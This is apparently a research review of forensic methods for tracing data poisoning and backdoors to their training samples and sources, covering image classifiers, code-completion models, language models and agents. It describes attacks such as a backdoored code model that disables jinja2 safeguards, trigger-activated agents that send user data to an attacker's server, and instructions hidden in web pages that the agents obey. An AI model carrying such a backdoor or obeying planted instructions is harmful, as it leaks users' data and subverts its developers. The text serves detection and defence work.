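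Shan and colleagues expect a false flag to be difficult to stage because the attacker needs access to the training data to find an input that both fools the model and points to particular training samples. They also want to see provenance records that are hard to tamper with before anyone assigns blame, and they call the study of data provenance for this purpose an open problem.

An intruder could more simply deceive an investigator by putting poisoned images in the folder that holds a vendor's deliveries, which requires no clever input. The traceback would correctly identify the images, but the investigator would wrongly accuse the vendor.

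### Correcting the scores of single samples

The tool outputs an unranked group of samples, so an investigator can't tell which of 300 flagged images to examine first. Scoring samples one by one would give a ranking, but the standard influence scores perform badly on poisoned samples. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) found a correctable cause in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*.

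In a deliberately easy test, researchers trained 30 classifiers to distinguish frogs from aeroplanes on 10,000 photographs, plus 150 images of a handwritten zero labelled "aeroplane". The models classified every new handwritten zero as an aeroplane. A model trained without the 150 zeros does little better than guess on handwritten digits, so those images were clearly responsible. Yet none of the four established scoring methods consistently ranked them among the five most influential training images, and influence functions ranked photographs of frogs highest.

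The zeros all looked similar, so the models learned them quickly, and the loss on them fell to a tiny fraction of the loss on the photographs. All four scores are proportional, directly or indirectly, to the gradient of the training sample's loss, which shrinks along with the loss. So the better a model learns a group of poisoned samples, the less influential each of them appears.

One of the four methods, TracInCP, uses checkpoints saved during training. At each checkpoint it multiplies the gradient of a training sample $z_i$ by the gradient of the failure event $\hat z$, and adds up the results:

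$$\text{TracInCP}(z_i, \hat z) = \sum_{t} \frac{\eta_t}{b}\, \langle g_i^{(t)}, \hat g^{(t)} \rangle$$

Here $g_i^{(t)}$ and $\hat g^{(t)}$ are the two gradients at checkpoint $t$, $\eta_t$ is the step size, and $b$ the size of the minibatches. The product is large when the gradients point the same way, but also when they are merely long. Hammoudeh and Lowd remove the effect of length by dividing each gradient by its norm:

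$$\text{GAS}(z_i, \hat z) = \sum_{t} \frac{\eta_t}{b}\, \frac{\langle g_i^{(t)}, \hat g^{(t)} \rangle}{\lVert g_i^{(t)} \rVert\, \lVert \hat g^{(t)} \rVert}$$

They call this correction renormalisation, and they call the new score gradient aggregated similarity (GAS). A sample scores highly if it pushed the model in the same direction as the failure event, regardless of how strongly. The same correction works for the other three methods. On the zeros, it improved the area under the precision-recall curve by up to 25 times. This area is 1 when every poisoned sample ranks above every clean one.

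They then tested four published attacks with much less poison than in the dirty-label tests of Shan and colleagues. Two were backdoors, one in speech recordings with about 1% poison and one in small photographs with 1.5%. The other two targeted individual inputs, one with 50 altered images in 25,000 photographs and the other with 50 altered sentences added to the 67,349 used to train a classifier that judges whether a text is positive or negative. GAS, or a version that rescales each layer of the network separately, identified the poison almost perfectly in the speech and text attacks and found most of it in the photographs. The text attack's poisoned share of 0.07% is close to the 0.05% of the road-sign case, but the road-sign attack uses a trigger, while the text attack was aimed at a chosen phrase.

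GAS needs checkpoints from the whole training run, while Shan and colleagues' tool needs only the final model and its training data. Keeping the checkpoints is an extra burden on the developer, but it also makes poison harder to hide. An attacker can design poisoned samples whose gradients look ordinary once training is over, but for the attack to work, those samples must push the model towards the wrong answer at some point during training. A method that examines many checkpoints has a chance of detecting this.

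Hammoudeh and Lowd use the same scores to look for the targets of an attack among a model's inputs. An ordinary input has many weak influences and few very strong ones, whereas an attacked input has an unusual cluster of very strong ones. They measure how far each score lies above the median for that input and rank the inputs by how extreme their highest scores are. This could help the road-sign developer decide which of many misread signs to investigate. To repair the model, they remove the most influential training samples and retrain, repeating this until the model classifies the target correctly. This stopping rule suits a repair but not an investigation, because it can leave poisoned samples behind. If 200 of the 300 poisoned road signs are enough for the backdoor, up to 199 could remain in the dataset with their source unidentified.

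### Poison that only changes labels

All the methods so far look for poison using a model already trained on the poisoned data. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, examine FLIP, an attack that makes this a serious weakness. FLIP changes only labels and leaves the images untouched. On CIFAR-10, changing 1,500 of the 50,000 labels planted a backdoor that made the model classify 99.7% of trucks with the trigger as deer. The trigger never appears in the training set, so an investigator who searches the flagged images for a trigger such as a yellow sticker will find only what appear to be ordinary labelling mistakes.

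To find out what makes such poison detectable, they kept the detection method fixed and changed only the features it used. The method is an old one. For each image $i$ with label $\tilde y_i$, it finds the $k$ images with the most similar features, $\mathcal{N}_k(i)$, and calculates the share with a different label:

$$d(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_k(i)} \mathbf{1}\left[\tilde y_j \ne \tilde y_i\right]$$

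Dey and Islam judged the scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with 0.5 equal to guessing. In an attack that labels dogs as cats, features from the poisoned model gave 0.546, while features from DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels, gave 0.967. As a control, they trained the same kind of network on the correct labels, and its features gave 0.995. The network could therefore expose the false labels, but training it to reproduce them had removed most of the evidence.

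They then deleted suspect images, trained new models on the rest and measured how much of the attack survived. They chose the suspects with a second score, which compares each image with the average features of every class to see whether another class fits better than the labelled one. They compared this score with SPECTRE, which searches the poisoned model's features and is the defence that FLIP's developers recommend.

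| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer | Class averages, DINOv2 features | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | Class averages, DINOv2 features | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

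An investigator also needs to know how many of the flagged images are clean. To catch 90% of the false labels in the truck attack, the audit had to flag 1,419 images, of which 69 were clean, for a precision of about 95%. In the dog attack it had to flag 3,432, of which 2,082 were clean, for a precision of about 39%. Cats and dogs look alike, so a wrongly labelled dog is easy to confuse with an unusual cat. Both figures depend on a cut-off chosen with knowledge of which labels were false. At a threshold a developer could set without that knowledge, the audit caught only 67.7% of the false labels in the dog attack.

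A developer who relies on the usual detection scores can also choose the wrong method. In the dog attack, Confident Learning, a published tool for finding labelling errors, had a slightly higher AUROC than the class-average audit (0.959 against 0.951). But after deletion and retraining, the attack success rate was 67.3% with Confident Learning and 25.7% with the class-average audit. The two measures can disagree because AUROC reflects the whole ranking, while a developer deletes only the top of it. The class-average audit was also easy to evade. When the attacker in the dog attack chose which labels to change so that the audit would miss them, it found only 1.4% of the changes, while the cruder neighbour method found 58.5%.

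These results suggest that traceback through the poisoned model may not work on label-only attacks. The six attacks that Shan and colleagues traced all left something in the images or programs themselves, and the study computes $v$ from the poisoned model's features and predictions. But their tool also uses the failure event, which Dey and Islam's audit does not, and the two studies never tested the same attack. The poisoned model's features can also be more useful than DINOv2's. On the dogs, a method that ignores labels and searches each class for a separate cluster scored an AUROC of 0.903 with the poisoned model's features and 0.122 with DINOv2's, because the poisoned model had learned the trigger and DINOv2 had not.

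Dey and Islam tested one dataset of everyday objects, which DINOv2 handles well, and warn that its features may work less well on medical scans or satellite pictures. Road signs are probably closer to everyday objects. The audit runs before training and uses about 8% of the computing resources needed to train the model once. A developer could therefore check each batch on arrival, and an investigator could check the January, April and July batches separately without trusting any of the three models trained on them.

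### Starting from two confirmed poisons

Label checks don't help with clean-label poison, and human inspection, which Shan and colleagues rely on for confirmation, can miss most of it. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of correctly labeled poisoned images. It proposes having an expert examine a few images very carefully, then using software to find similar ones.

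Their standard set of verified images for CIFAR-10 has only 22, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. Training a detector on so few examples would fail, so SAGE learns nothing from them. It uses a network that the researchers had trained on a different set of photographs to place similar images close together. For each remaining training image $i$, it then estimates the probability of poison as a weighted average over the verified images:

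$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_{j} e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_{j} e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of images $i$ and $j$, $g_j$ is 1 for a confirmed poison and 0 for a clean image, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the closest images dominate. SAGE discards every image with a value of 0.5 or more. Checking 50,000 images takes about four minutes.

SAGE found on average at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 when tested against three clean-label attacks without triggers, including Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew. It removed 769 to 995 images, less than 2% of the dataset, and the attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. On Tiny ImageNet, a more varied set of photographs, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, but the attack success rate fell from 30% to 10%. Four clean-label backdoor attacks were harder to stop, though SAGE reduced their success rate from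 around 90% or more to between 13% and 46%.

On CIFAR-10, between 35% and 51% of the images SAGE removed were clean. A developer who can spare a few hundred photographs can tolerate that, but the rate is far too high for an investigator who wants to name a vendor. SAGE also made more errors when Han and colleagues picked the verified clean images at random instead of evenly from each class, wrongly removing 1,500 to 2,200 images instead of about 200.

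SAGE could be useful after a traceback, because it needs two confirmed poisons to start from and tracing a failure event is one way to find them. A similarity search could then look for poisoned images that the traceback missed because they had little effect on the failure, such as those from the less competent vendor. Neither Han and colleagues nor Shan and colleagues tried this combination. SAGE assumes that the remaining poison resembles the verified examples, so an attacker who varied the poisoned images enough might escape it. The researchers acknowledge this weakness but have not tested it, and they have not measured what happens if the expert mistakes a poisoned image for a clean one.

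## Experiments that trace a failure to training samples in language models

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Developers usually train it in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge general collection. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller set of examples for a purpose such as following instructions or completing code. Attackers can poison the data used in either stage. The failure event is a prompt together with the model's bad response.

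Traceback methods for classifiers don't carry over easily to language models. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, point out that a fine-tuning set can hold millions of code samples, too many to test one by one against each failure, and that large training pipelines don't keep the gradients. An investigator who still has the data and the finished model can recompute the gradients, but this takes a lot of storage or computing time. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, worked with the open model Llama 2. One full gradient for its smallest version, which has seven billion parameters, takes up about 25 GB, so storing one for each of 5,000 training samples would take about 125 TB. Two methods that compress the gradients needed much less storage, but took 140 and 193 hours on a fine-tuning set of that size.

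Poisoned text can also look ordinary. A code file with one unsafe line resembles many files in which a careless programmer made the same mistake. The tool that Shan and colleagues built for classifiers depends on poisoned samples being separable from clean ones, which may not be true of text.

### Tracing a bad code completion

Gao and colleagues built CodeTracer for developers of models that autocomplete code. In their scenario, an attacker publishes poisoned files in public GitHub repositories, makes the repositories look popular, and waits for a developer to fine-tune a model on them. In one example, the programmer's file contains a comment with the instruction to process a web page template by "the secure method". The poisoned model suggests code that loads jinja2, a library for filling in templates, under a different name. The code uses jinja2 in a way that turns off its protection against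 malicious input, so a programmer who accepts the suggestion adds a security hole to the website.

CodeTracer needs the bad completion, the prompt that produced it, and the fine-tuning files. It works in three steps:

1. A separate language model, GPT-4.1 by default, reads the prompt and the completion and writes a structured description called a fingerprint. This names the type of vulnerability, gives a standard form of the unsafe code, lists disguises an attacker might use, and includes the unsafe snippet itself.
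2. The tool splits every training file into functions and uses a network trained on code to turn each function into a list of numbers, so that similar code gets similar numbers. It does the same with the unsafe snippet and keeps the 500 files that match it best.
3. GPT-4.1 compares each of the 500 files with the fingerprint and decides whether the file contains the same unsafe behaviour. The tool flags the files for which the answer is yes.

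The score in the second step is

$$\mathcal{H}(\hat c, d) = \max_{i}\ \cos\left(f(\hat c), f(d_i)\right)$$

where $\hat c$ is the unsafe snippet, $d_i$ the functions in file $d$, and $f$ the code network. Taking the maximum instead of the average means that one malicious function is enough to bring up a long and otherwise harmless file.

Gao and colleagues tested eight attacks on three vulnerabilities. They mixed 20 poisoned Python files with 80,000 clean ones, a share of 0.025%, which is half that of the road-sign case. One attack, TrojanPuzzle, used 140 poisoned files because it needs seven variants of each. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files in any of the 24 combinations, while Poison Forensics, the classifier tool, missed between 17% and 89%. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the disguise, because poisoned code that resembles clean code doesn't form its own cluster.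 The small share of poison can't be the whole explanation, because the same tool found nearly all the poison in image sets where the share was only 0.01%.

All three steps of CodeTracer matter. On the jinja2 vulnerability, its miss rate was 31% to 51% without the fingerprint, 40% to 85% when a clustering method replaced GPT-4.1's final judgement, and 40% to 95% when the second step compared text instead of code. In that last test, the miss rate was highest for TrojanPuzzle, which replaces telltale words with random ones.

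### How many of the flagged files are poisoned

The miss rate gives CodeTracer's recall, but an investigator who wants to name a source also needs its precision. In the SIMPLE attack on jinja2, whose trigger is a comment line, CodeTracer wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files. Gao and colleagues report this as a false positive rate of 0.00, which is correct to two decimals. Their accuracy count for the same test agrees, with 79,980 of 80,020 files classified correctly. But the tool found only about 19.8 poisoned files on average, so its precision was

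$$\frac{19.8}{19.8 + 40} \approx 33\%$$

and about two in three flagged files were innocent. The same calculation for other tests gives the following figures.

| Tool | Attack and vulnerability | Poisoned files | Found on average | Clean files flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeTracer | SIMPLE, jinja2 | 20 | 19.8 | 40 | 33% |
| CodeTracer | CodePoisoner, requests | 20 | 19.8 | 25 | 44% |
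| CodeTracer | CodeBreaker-GPT, requests | 20 | 20 | 72 | 22% |
| CodeTracer | TrojanPuzzle, jinja2 | 140 | 135.8 | 52 | 72% |
| Poison Forensics | SIMPLE, jinja2 | 20 | 7.4 | 163 | 4% |

The second and third rows show CodeTracer's best and worst results among the attacks with 20 poisoned files. The requests library fetches web pages, and the attack makes the model switch off the library's security checks.

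Many of the unpoisoned files probably contain the same unsafe code because their programmers were careless. CodeTracer never examines the poisoned model, so it can't distinguish a file that caused the model to write unsafe code from one that merely contains similar code. Still, a person can read 60 files in an afternoon. In the SIMPLE attack, the poisoned files also share the trigger comment, which should help the reader identify them. Gao and colleagues did not test such a review.

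For SIMPLE on jinja2, removing the files that CodeTracer flagged cut the attack success rate from 52% to 2%, while removing those that Poison Forensics flagged cut it to 40%. So CodeTracer's list included the files responsible for the attack, along with some that weren't.

In a larger test with 8 million clean files, CodeTracer again missed at most 2% of the poison and had a false positive rate of 0.00. Only 500 files reach the final step, so the tool can flag at most 500, and even 480 wrong flags would round to a rate of 0.00. The false positive rate is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, since precision could have been anywhere from 4% to 100%.

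Attackers who knew how CodeTracer worked had little success against it. Padding the malicious function with irrelevant code raised the miss rate to 5%, and adding comments that told the judging model to ignore the unsafe lines raised it to 2%. False reports are a bigger problem, as Gao and colleagues admit. If someone reported an invented completion, CodeTracer would look for files containing the invented code and could list only innocent people's work. The researchers suggest that a person screen the reports first.

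### Comparing what happens inside the model

CodeTracer suits failures that a reader can recognise as unsafe code. Li and colleagues' method, RepT, can be used on other kinds of bad output because it traces failures through the model. Each layer of a language model turns each token into a list of numbers called a representation. RepT computes the gradient with respect to a representation rather than the parameters. This gradient shows how the representation would have to change to make a given response more likely, and it has a few thousand numbers per token instead of billions.

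RepT gives every training sample and every failure event $z$ a signature that joins two such lists:

$$h(z) = \left[\,H(z)_{\text{last}}\,;\; g(z)_{\text{first}}\,\right]$$

Here $H(z)_{\text{last}}$ is the representation of the prompt's last token, which summarises the prompt just before the response begins, and $g(z)_{\text{first}}$ is the gradient at the start of the response. Both come from a single layer, usually one whose representations differ most from those of the previous layer. A training sample's score is the cosine similarity between its signature and that of the failure event. RepT took 26 minutes on the full seven-billion-parameter model, where the compressed gradient methods had taken 140 hours or more.

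For the backdoor test, Li and colleagues took 5,000 instructions with ordinary responses and poisoned 5% of them, or 250. They put the letters "TY" in front of the instruction as a trigger and changed the sentiment of the response. They fine-tuned three open models of seven or eight billion parameters on this data, and the trigger worked more than 99% of the time on each. They then asked seven methods to rank the training samples by their contribution to a triggered response. The results for one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, are typical:

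| Method | Poisoned among the top 10 | Poisoned among the top 250 | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepT | 100% | 99.7% | 1.000 |
| LESS | 24.2% | 7.7% | 0.113 |
| TracIn | 6.0% | 6.5% | 0.066 |
| Influence functions | 2.3% | 4.8% | 0.054 |
| Random order | 5% | 5% | 0.05 |

Since there were 250 poisoned samples, the middle column gives both precision and recall. RepT found about 249 of them. The other methods, which all use parameter gradients, did little better than chance.

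Li and colleagues offer several explanations. The signal is weak because the effect of one sample is spread over billions of parameters. Short responses also produce larger gradients, because the loss averages over a response's tokens. But length can't be the main problem here, since LESS uses cosine similarity, which removes the effect of gradient size, and it still did badly. More likely, poisoned and clean samples had similar gradients because they differed only by a short prefix and the tone of the response. When the researchers instead planted 250 openly harmful examples, which look nothing like ordinary instructions, at least 90% of LESS's top ten were harmful on all three models, but its precision fell below 30% over the top 250.

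RepT's near-perfect scores come from favourable conditions. The poisoned share was 5%, which is 200 times the share in most of the CodeTracer tests. Every poisoned prompt and every failure event had the same trigger in the same place, which made the poisoned samples easy to find for a method that looks for similar prompts. In a further test, 100 of 1,000 samples contained a factual error, such as giving silver the chemical symbol for sodium. RepT again found most of them, but they were all about the same subject, and the other samples were random instructions. If the clean data had included true statements about silver, they might have misled RepT.

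### Repeated facts and look-alike documents

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark by fine-tuning a four-billion-parameter model on invented facts, for example that a made-up function always returns the same value. The model can't have learned these facts in pretraining, so the researchers know exactly which documents are responsible for each answer. They stated each fact in between 1 and 50 differently worded documents, and in some versions added distractors, which resemble the test question but concern something else. A pretraining corpus likewise repeats a fact such as Marie Curie's birthplace in many articles, alongside statements about where other people were born.

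The attribution methods got worse as the data became more realistic. TRAK, a gradient-based method, found about 90% of the responsible documents when each of 50 facts appeared once, but less than 10% when each appeared 50 times. EK-FAC, which approximates influence functions for large networks, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding distractors reduced TRAK's score to almost zero and also lowered EK-FAC's. Comparing only the final representations did badly throughout, which makes it more plausible that RepT needs the gradient half of its signature. BM25, a decades-old keyword search that gives more weight to rare words, did well in every setting.

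Yu and colleagues traced much of the trouble to the usual training loss, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability $p$ that the model gives to the correct token. They compared it with the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The gradients of the two losses are related by

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{CE}} = (1-p)\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{nlo}}$$

If the model has learned a token so well that $p$ is 0.99, the cross-entropy gradient is only a hundredth of the other gradient. The token that states the invented fact therefore contributes almost nothing to its document's score. Hammoudeh and Lowd found this effect in classifiers. In a text document, the few informative tokens are also averaged with all the rest, which dilutes their contribution further.

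The researchers therefore switched to the gradient of a log-odds loss and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens of each document. They tested both changes on a simple method that multiplies gradients, using 50 facts, 50 documents for each fact, and distractors. Without either change, the method found 1% of the responsible documents. It found 30% with the token selection alone, 35% with the log-odds loss alone, and 100% with both. On an older benchmark, the log-odds loss improved three methods by up to 4.9 times, measured by retraining without the documents they identified.

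The distractor test involved about 5,000 documents, far fewer than a pretraining corpus. Yu and colleagues use invented facts because the direct check, retraining a large model without the suspected documents, costs too much. It is therefore hard to say how these methods would perform on a full pretraining corpus. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, 2025) compared attribution methods on three smaller tasks: selecting training data, filtering toxic text and tracing facts. No method was best on all three, simple methods were competitive, and the results depended on the details of each test.

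A keyword search is a sensible start, since it takes little compute and can cover a large corpus. It works when the bad output and the poison share unusual words, as they did with the invented facts. An attacker can avoid this overlap. One of the attacks on code models stored the library's name in an encoded form that the program decodes when it runs, so a search for the name would miss it.

### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

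Poisoned data may contain nothing a reader would object to. In subliminal learning, a language model picks up a trait from training data that has no apparent connection to the trait. Cloud and colleagues published the original work in *Nature* in 2026, and *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes their main experiments. A "teacher" model with some trait, such as a fondness for a particular animal, wrote sequences of numbers. A filter discarded the 23% to 38% of sequences with the wrong format, and the researchers fine-tuned a "student" model on 10,000 of the rest. The student acquired the teacher's preference. The effect also occurred when the training data was computer code or written-out reasoning.

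Content filters and human reviewers can't detect such data because the numbers look like any others. Attribution could help in principle, since it measures a sample's effect on the model rather than its meaning. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, using three open models with one, three and seven billion parameters, and three animals for each model. They asked each student for its favourite animal 200 times and averaged the answers over ten training runs.

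They ranked the training data with EK-FAC and two versions of a simpler score, close to Hammoudeh and Lowd's GAS with only the last checkpoint. They then trained new students on the top-ranked and bottom-ranked tenths. If a ranking is good, only the students trained on the top-ranked tenth should show the preference.

The quality of the rankings varied widely. On the three-billion-parameter model, EK-FAC worked well for a preference for dogs, where the top 30% of samples were enough to produce the whole effect, but gave a much weaker separation for elephants. Ranking whole samples worked poorly on the smallest model and hardly at all on the largest, except for dogs. Ranking individual tokens was more reliable, and EK-FAC gave some separation in every case. The simpler scores had no clear effect in more than a third of the settings. Weckbecker and colleagues couldn't explain why only some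 combinations worked, and they conclude that nobody should rely on sample rankings without checking them in each new setting.

Selecting tokens probably works better because a small part of the data carries most of the signal. When teacher models with different preferences generate numbers under the same conditions, their sequences differ only at "divergence tokens", roughly a tenth of the data. Selecting these tokens was the most effective approach overall. But finding them requires comparison with other teachers whose preferences are known, and an investigator usually has no such models and may not know what trait to look for.

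The trait an investigator notices in a student model may also differ from the one its teacher had. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports on 30 traits and finds that they transfer in clusters, so a teacher with one trait can shift related traits in the student. The teacher can also be several models back. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* followed seven traits through a series of students, each learning from the one before, and found that the traits mostly faded or held steady. Other researchers, cited in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, have found subliminal learning brittle, so an attacker couldn't count on it.

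In such a case, it matters more which model wrote the 10,000 number sequences than which of them had the most effect. The same teacher wrote all of them, and a record of that would be enough to identify it without any attribution.

### Investigating without the training data

Often the investigator has only the model. The developer may have downloaded it from someone who never released the data, or the attacker may have deleted the poisoned files. Then there are no samples to trace, and the investigator can at best find out whether the model has a backdoor and what the poison was about.

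In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied how to find a backdoor's trigger, using about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their investigator can read the model's parameters and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, such as answering harmful requests that the model should refuse. They added each of about 24,000 random tokens to some 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the misbehaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

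This result has a major limitation, because the researchers had included the planted trigger in the list of candidates. An investigator who did not know the trigger could try every token in the vocabulary, which would cover one-word triggers such as "pls" but not phrases such as "the year is 2027". Three methods that use gradients to search for triggers without such a list never found the planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, inputs that make a model misbehave even if it was not poisoned.

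Jailbreaks also made the ranking less reliable. In one poisoned model, 97% of random tokens triggered the misbehaviour, so ranking the planted trigger first was meaningless. In two others, the planted trigger ranked 23rd and 345th. To tell triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly the input and the parameters together control the refusal behaviour. Planted triggers tend to bypass that mechanism more than most jailbreaks do. A filter based on this measure removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

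Even a successful search may identify the wrong phrase. A model whose poisoned examples mentioned Joe Biden also misbehaved in response to the names Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time. If the training data later became available, an investigator who searched it for "Obama" would miss the poisoned examples.

Some attacks have no trigger. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studies poison that makes a model insert certain content whenever it does a certain task, such as a mention of Guatemala in every short verse. The investigator needs no access to the parameters or the data, only the outputs of the suspect model and the base model it was fine-tuned from. If the base model never shows the behaviour, the poison probably entered during fine-tuning, which narrows the search.

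The method first looks for the affected task. It gives both models the same prompts from 141 candidate tasks and compares their probabilities for the next token, $p$ and $q$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$D(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The method keeps the three tasks on which the suspect and base models differ most. Because harmless fine-tuning also changes a model, the method then samples responses to those tasks and looks for a word or phrase that appears in at least 60% of the suspect model's responses and in none of the base model's.

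Sun and colleagues tested the method on 108 versions of an eight-billion-parameter model, each fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. It identified the correct task for 56 of them. Many of the attacks had not worked well. Among the 53 that produced the planted content at least 60% of the time, the method was right for 45. It also flagged one of 30 clean models, because that model had learned to write "make sure" when summarising dialogues.

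Without the affected task on its list of candidates, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. It also did worse when the fine-tuning data was more varied. It named the correct task for 8 of 12 poisoned models when the clean examples came from 20 tasks, but for at most 2 when they came from 40 or 100. Keeping ten suspect tasks instead of three brought the number back to 8, but generating the responses took about three times as much computation.

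A search of this kind can still give an investigator something to look for in the data. In one model, the attacker had planted the names of Central American countries, varying the country between responses. The method detected the poison mainly through the word "shiny", which appeared in 3 of the 10 poisoned examples and none of the 1,000 clean ones, though the attacker presumably had not chosen it as part of the message. If the developer had kept the fine-tuning files, a search for "shiny" would have found those three examples.

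## Experiments on whether the route or the date of poisoning shows in the model

Tests on a model can sometimes recover a few words of the poison. An investigator would also like them to show how and when the poison entered the training set. If poison from a vendor produced a different backdoor from poison that arrived during use, or if old backdoors were reliably weaker than new ones, some quick tests would narrow the search before anyone opened the training data.

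### Three routes into the same kind of agent

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison of routes. Its experiments use agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as calling a program or clicking on a web page. Developers fine-tune agents on traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent saw and what it did next. Often a stronger model, called the teacher, produces the traces by working through tasks unsupervised.

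The researchers used two test environments. In τ-Bench, the agent handles customer requests for a shop or an airline, and in WebArena, it does tasks on websites. In the main tests, the backdoor made the agent send the user's data or current goal to the attacker's server when the trigger appeared. The researchers also tried a WebArena backdoor that sent the agent to the attacker's website instead, and it worked 69% of the time.

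In direct poisoning, the attacker supplies some of the traces. For τ-Bench, the researchers mixed poisoned traces into 4,000 clean ones from the shop. The trigger was a harmless-looking privacy notice at the end of a customer record. In each poisoned trace, the agent sent the record away after the notice appeared. For WebArena, they copied examples from a set of 45,000, hid the trigger in a part of the page that software reads but people don't see, and replaced the correct action with one that leaked data.

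In the base-model attack, the attacker publishes a model that already has the backdoor, and the developer fine-tunes it on clean data. The researchers started with models they had poisoned directly, at poison rates of 50% for τ-Bench and 25% for WebArena. They then fine-tuned the τ-Bench models on 1,000 to 5,000 clean examples and the WebArena models on the original web data without the poison.

In environment poisoning, the attacker puts instructions into a web page or a tool's output that the teacher reads while collecting traces, without touching the data or the model. The teacher obeys, and the developer saves the trace as a good example. In WebArena, the researchers hid instructions for AI agents to register their goal with a server before continuing. These traces also had to pass two automatic checks by other models, one of which scored their quality. The researchers used the same text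 as the trigger when testing the finished agent.

| Route | Poison in the developer's own data | Attack success, τ-Bench | Attack success, WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct poisoning | 200 traces (5%) in τ-Bench, 454 examples (1%) in WebArena | 99.7% | 99.1% |
| Poisoned base model | None | Over 90% | 100% |
| Poisoned environment | 200 traces (5%) in τ-Bench, 1,242 examples (2.3%) in WebArena | 100% | 91.7% |

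An investigator couldn't identify the route from these success rates, because they differ less between rows than they did when the researchers changed the model or the trigger. Direct poisoning at 5% succeeded 99.7% of the time on a model with seven billion parameters but 47% of the time on one with three billion. On the web, a trigger of random characters worked 8.4% of the time, while a readable one of the same length worked 98.2% of the time. The comparison is also loose because the models and poison shares differ from row to row. Nobody tried to predict the route from an agent's behaviour.

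Ordinary performance is no better a guide. The seven-billion-parameter model completed 22.6% of the shop tasks before fine-tuning. It completed 41.7% after clean fine-tuning, 35.4% after direct poisoning and 43.8% after environment poisoning, each with an uncertainty of about 2.6 points. Poisoned agents may perform slightly worse than clean ones, but a developer who sees performance rise from 22.6% to 35.4% has no version fine-tuned on clean data to compare it with.

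The type of task an agent fails on is a slightly better clue. The researchers trained agents on poisoned shop traces and tested them on airline tasks. At a 5% poisoning rate, the smaller model leaked data in 1% of the airline tests, so its failures pointed to the shop data. The larger model leaked data in 82% of them, so an investigator who started from one of those failures might search the wrong traces.

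Comparisons with other models are more useful. If the developer kept the original download, an investigator can test it with the trigger, and a leak would mean that the backdoor came with the base model. A defence that looks for unusual changes between the base model and the fine-tuned one did much worse. It caught every triggered task but also flagged 97% of harmless tasks in τ-Bench and all of them in WebArena.

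Environment poisoning can also leave a clue in the trigger, because the injected text contained instructions. Models sometimes follow such text without any poisoning, a weakness that prompt injection exploits. Before fine-tuning, the student models followed it in 17% of the τ-Bench tests and 41% of the WebArena tests, so the investigator has to check that the suspect agent follows it much more often than a clean one does. A privacy notice contains no instructions, so an agent that leaks data after reading one has probably learned to do so. But a direct poisoner can also use a trigger that looks like an injection, so instructions in the trigger don't prove that the poison came through the environment.

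The two poisoning routes differ more in the saved traces than in the finished agents. AprielGuard, a model that screens text for harmful content, flagged 69.3% of the web examples poisoned through the environment and only 3.2% of those poisoned directly. The environment-poisoned traces still contained the orders to the teacher, so an investigator could read them and see which page they came from. On τ-Bench the gap in flag rates was small, 9.7% against 4.3%.

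### Using a backdoor's strength to estimate its age

Clean training can weaken a backdoor. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave three programming agents a backdoor that made them upload a file of passwords whenever a certain comment appeared in the code. The backdoor worked in all 100 test cases. After 3,000 updates of clean fine-tuning, it worked in 8%, 20% and 7% of cases on the 3, 7 and 30 billion parameter models, respectively.

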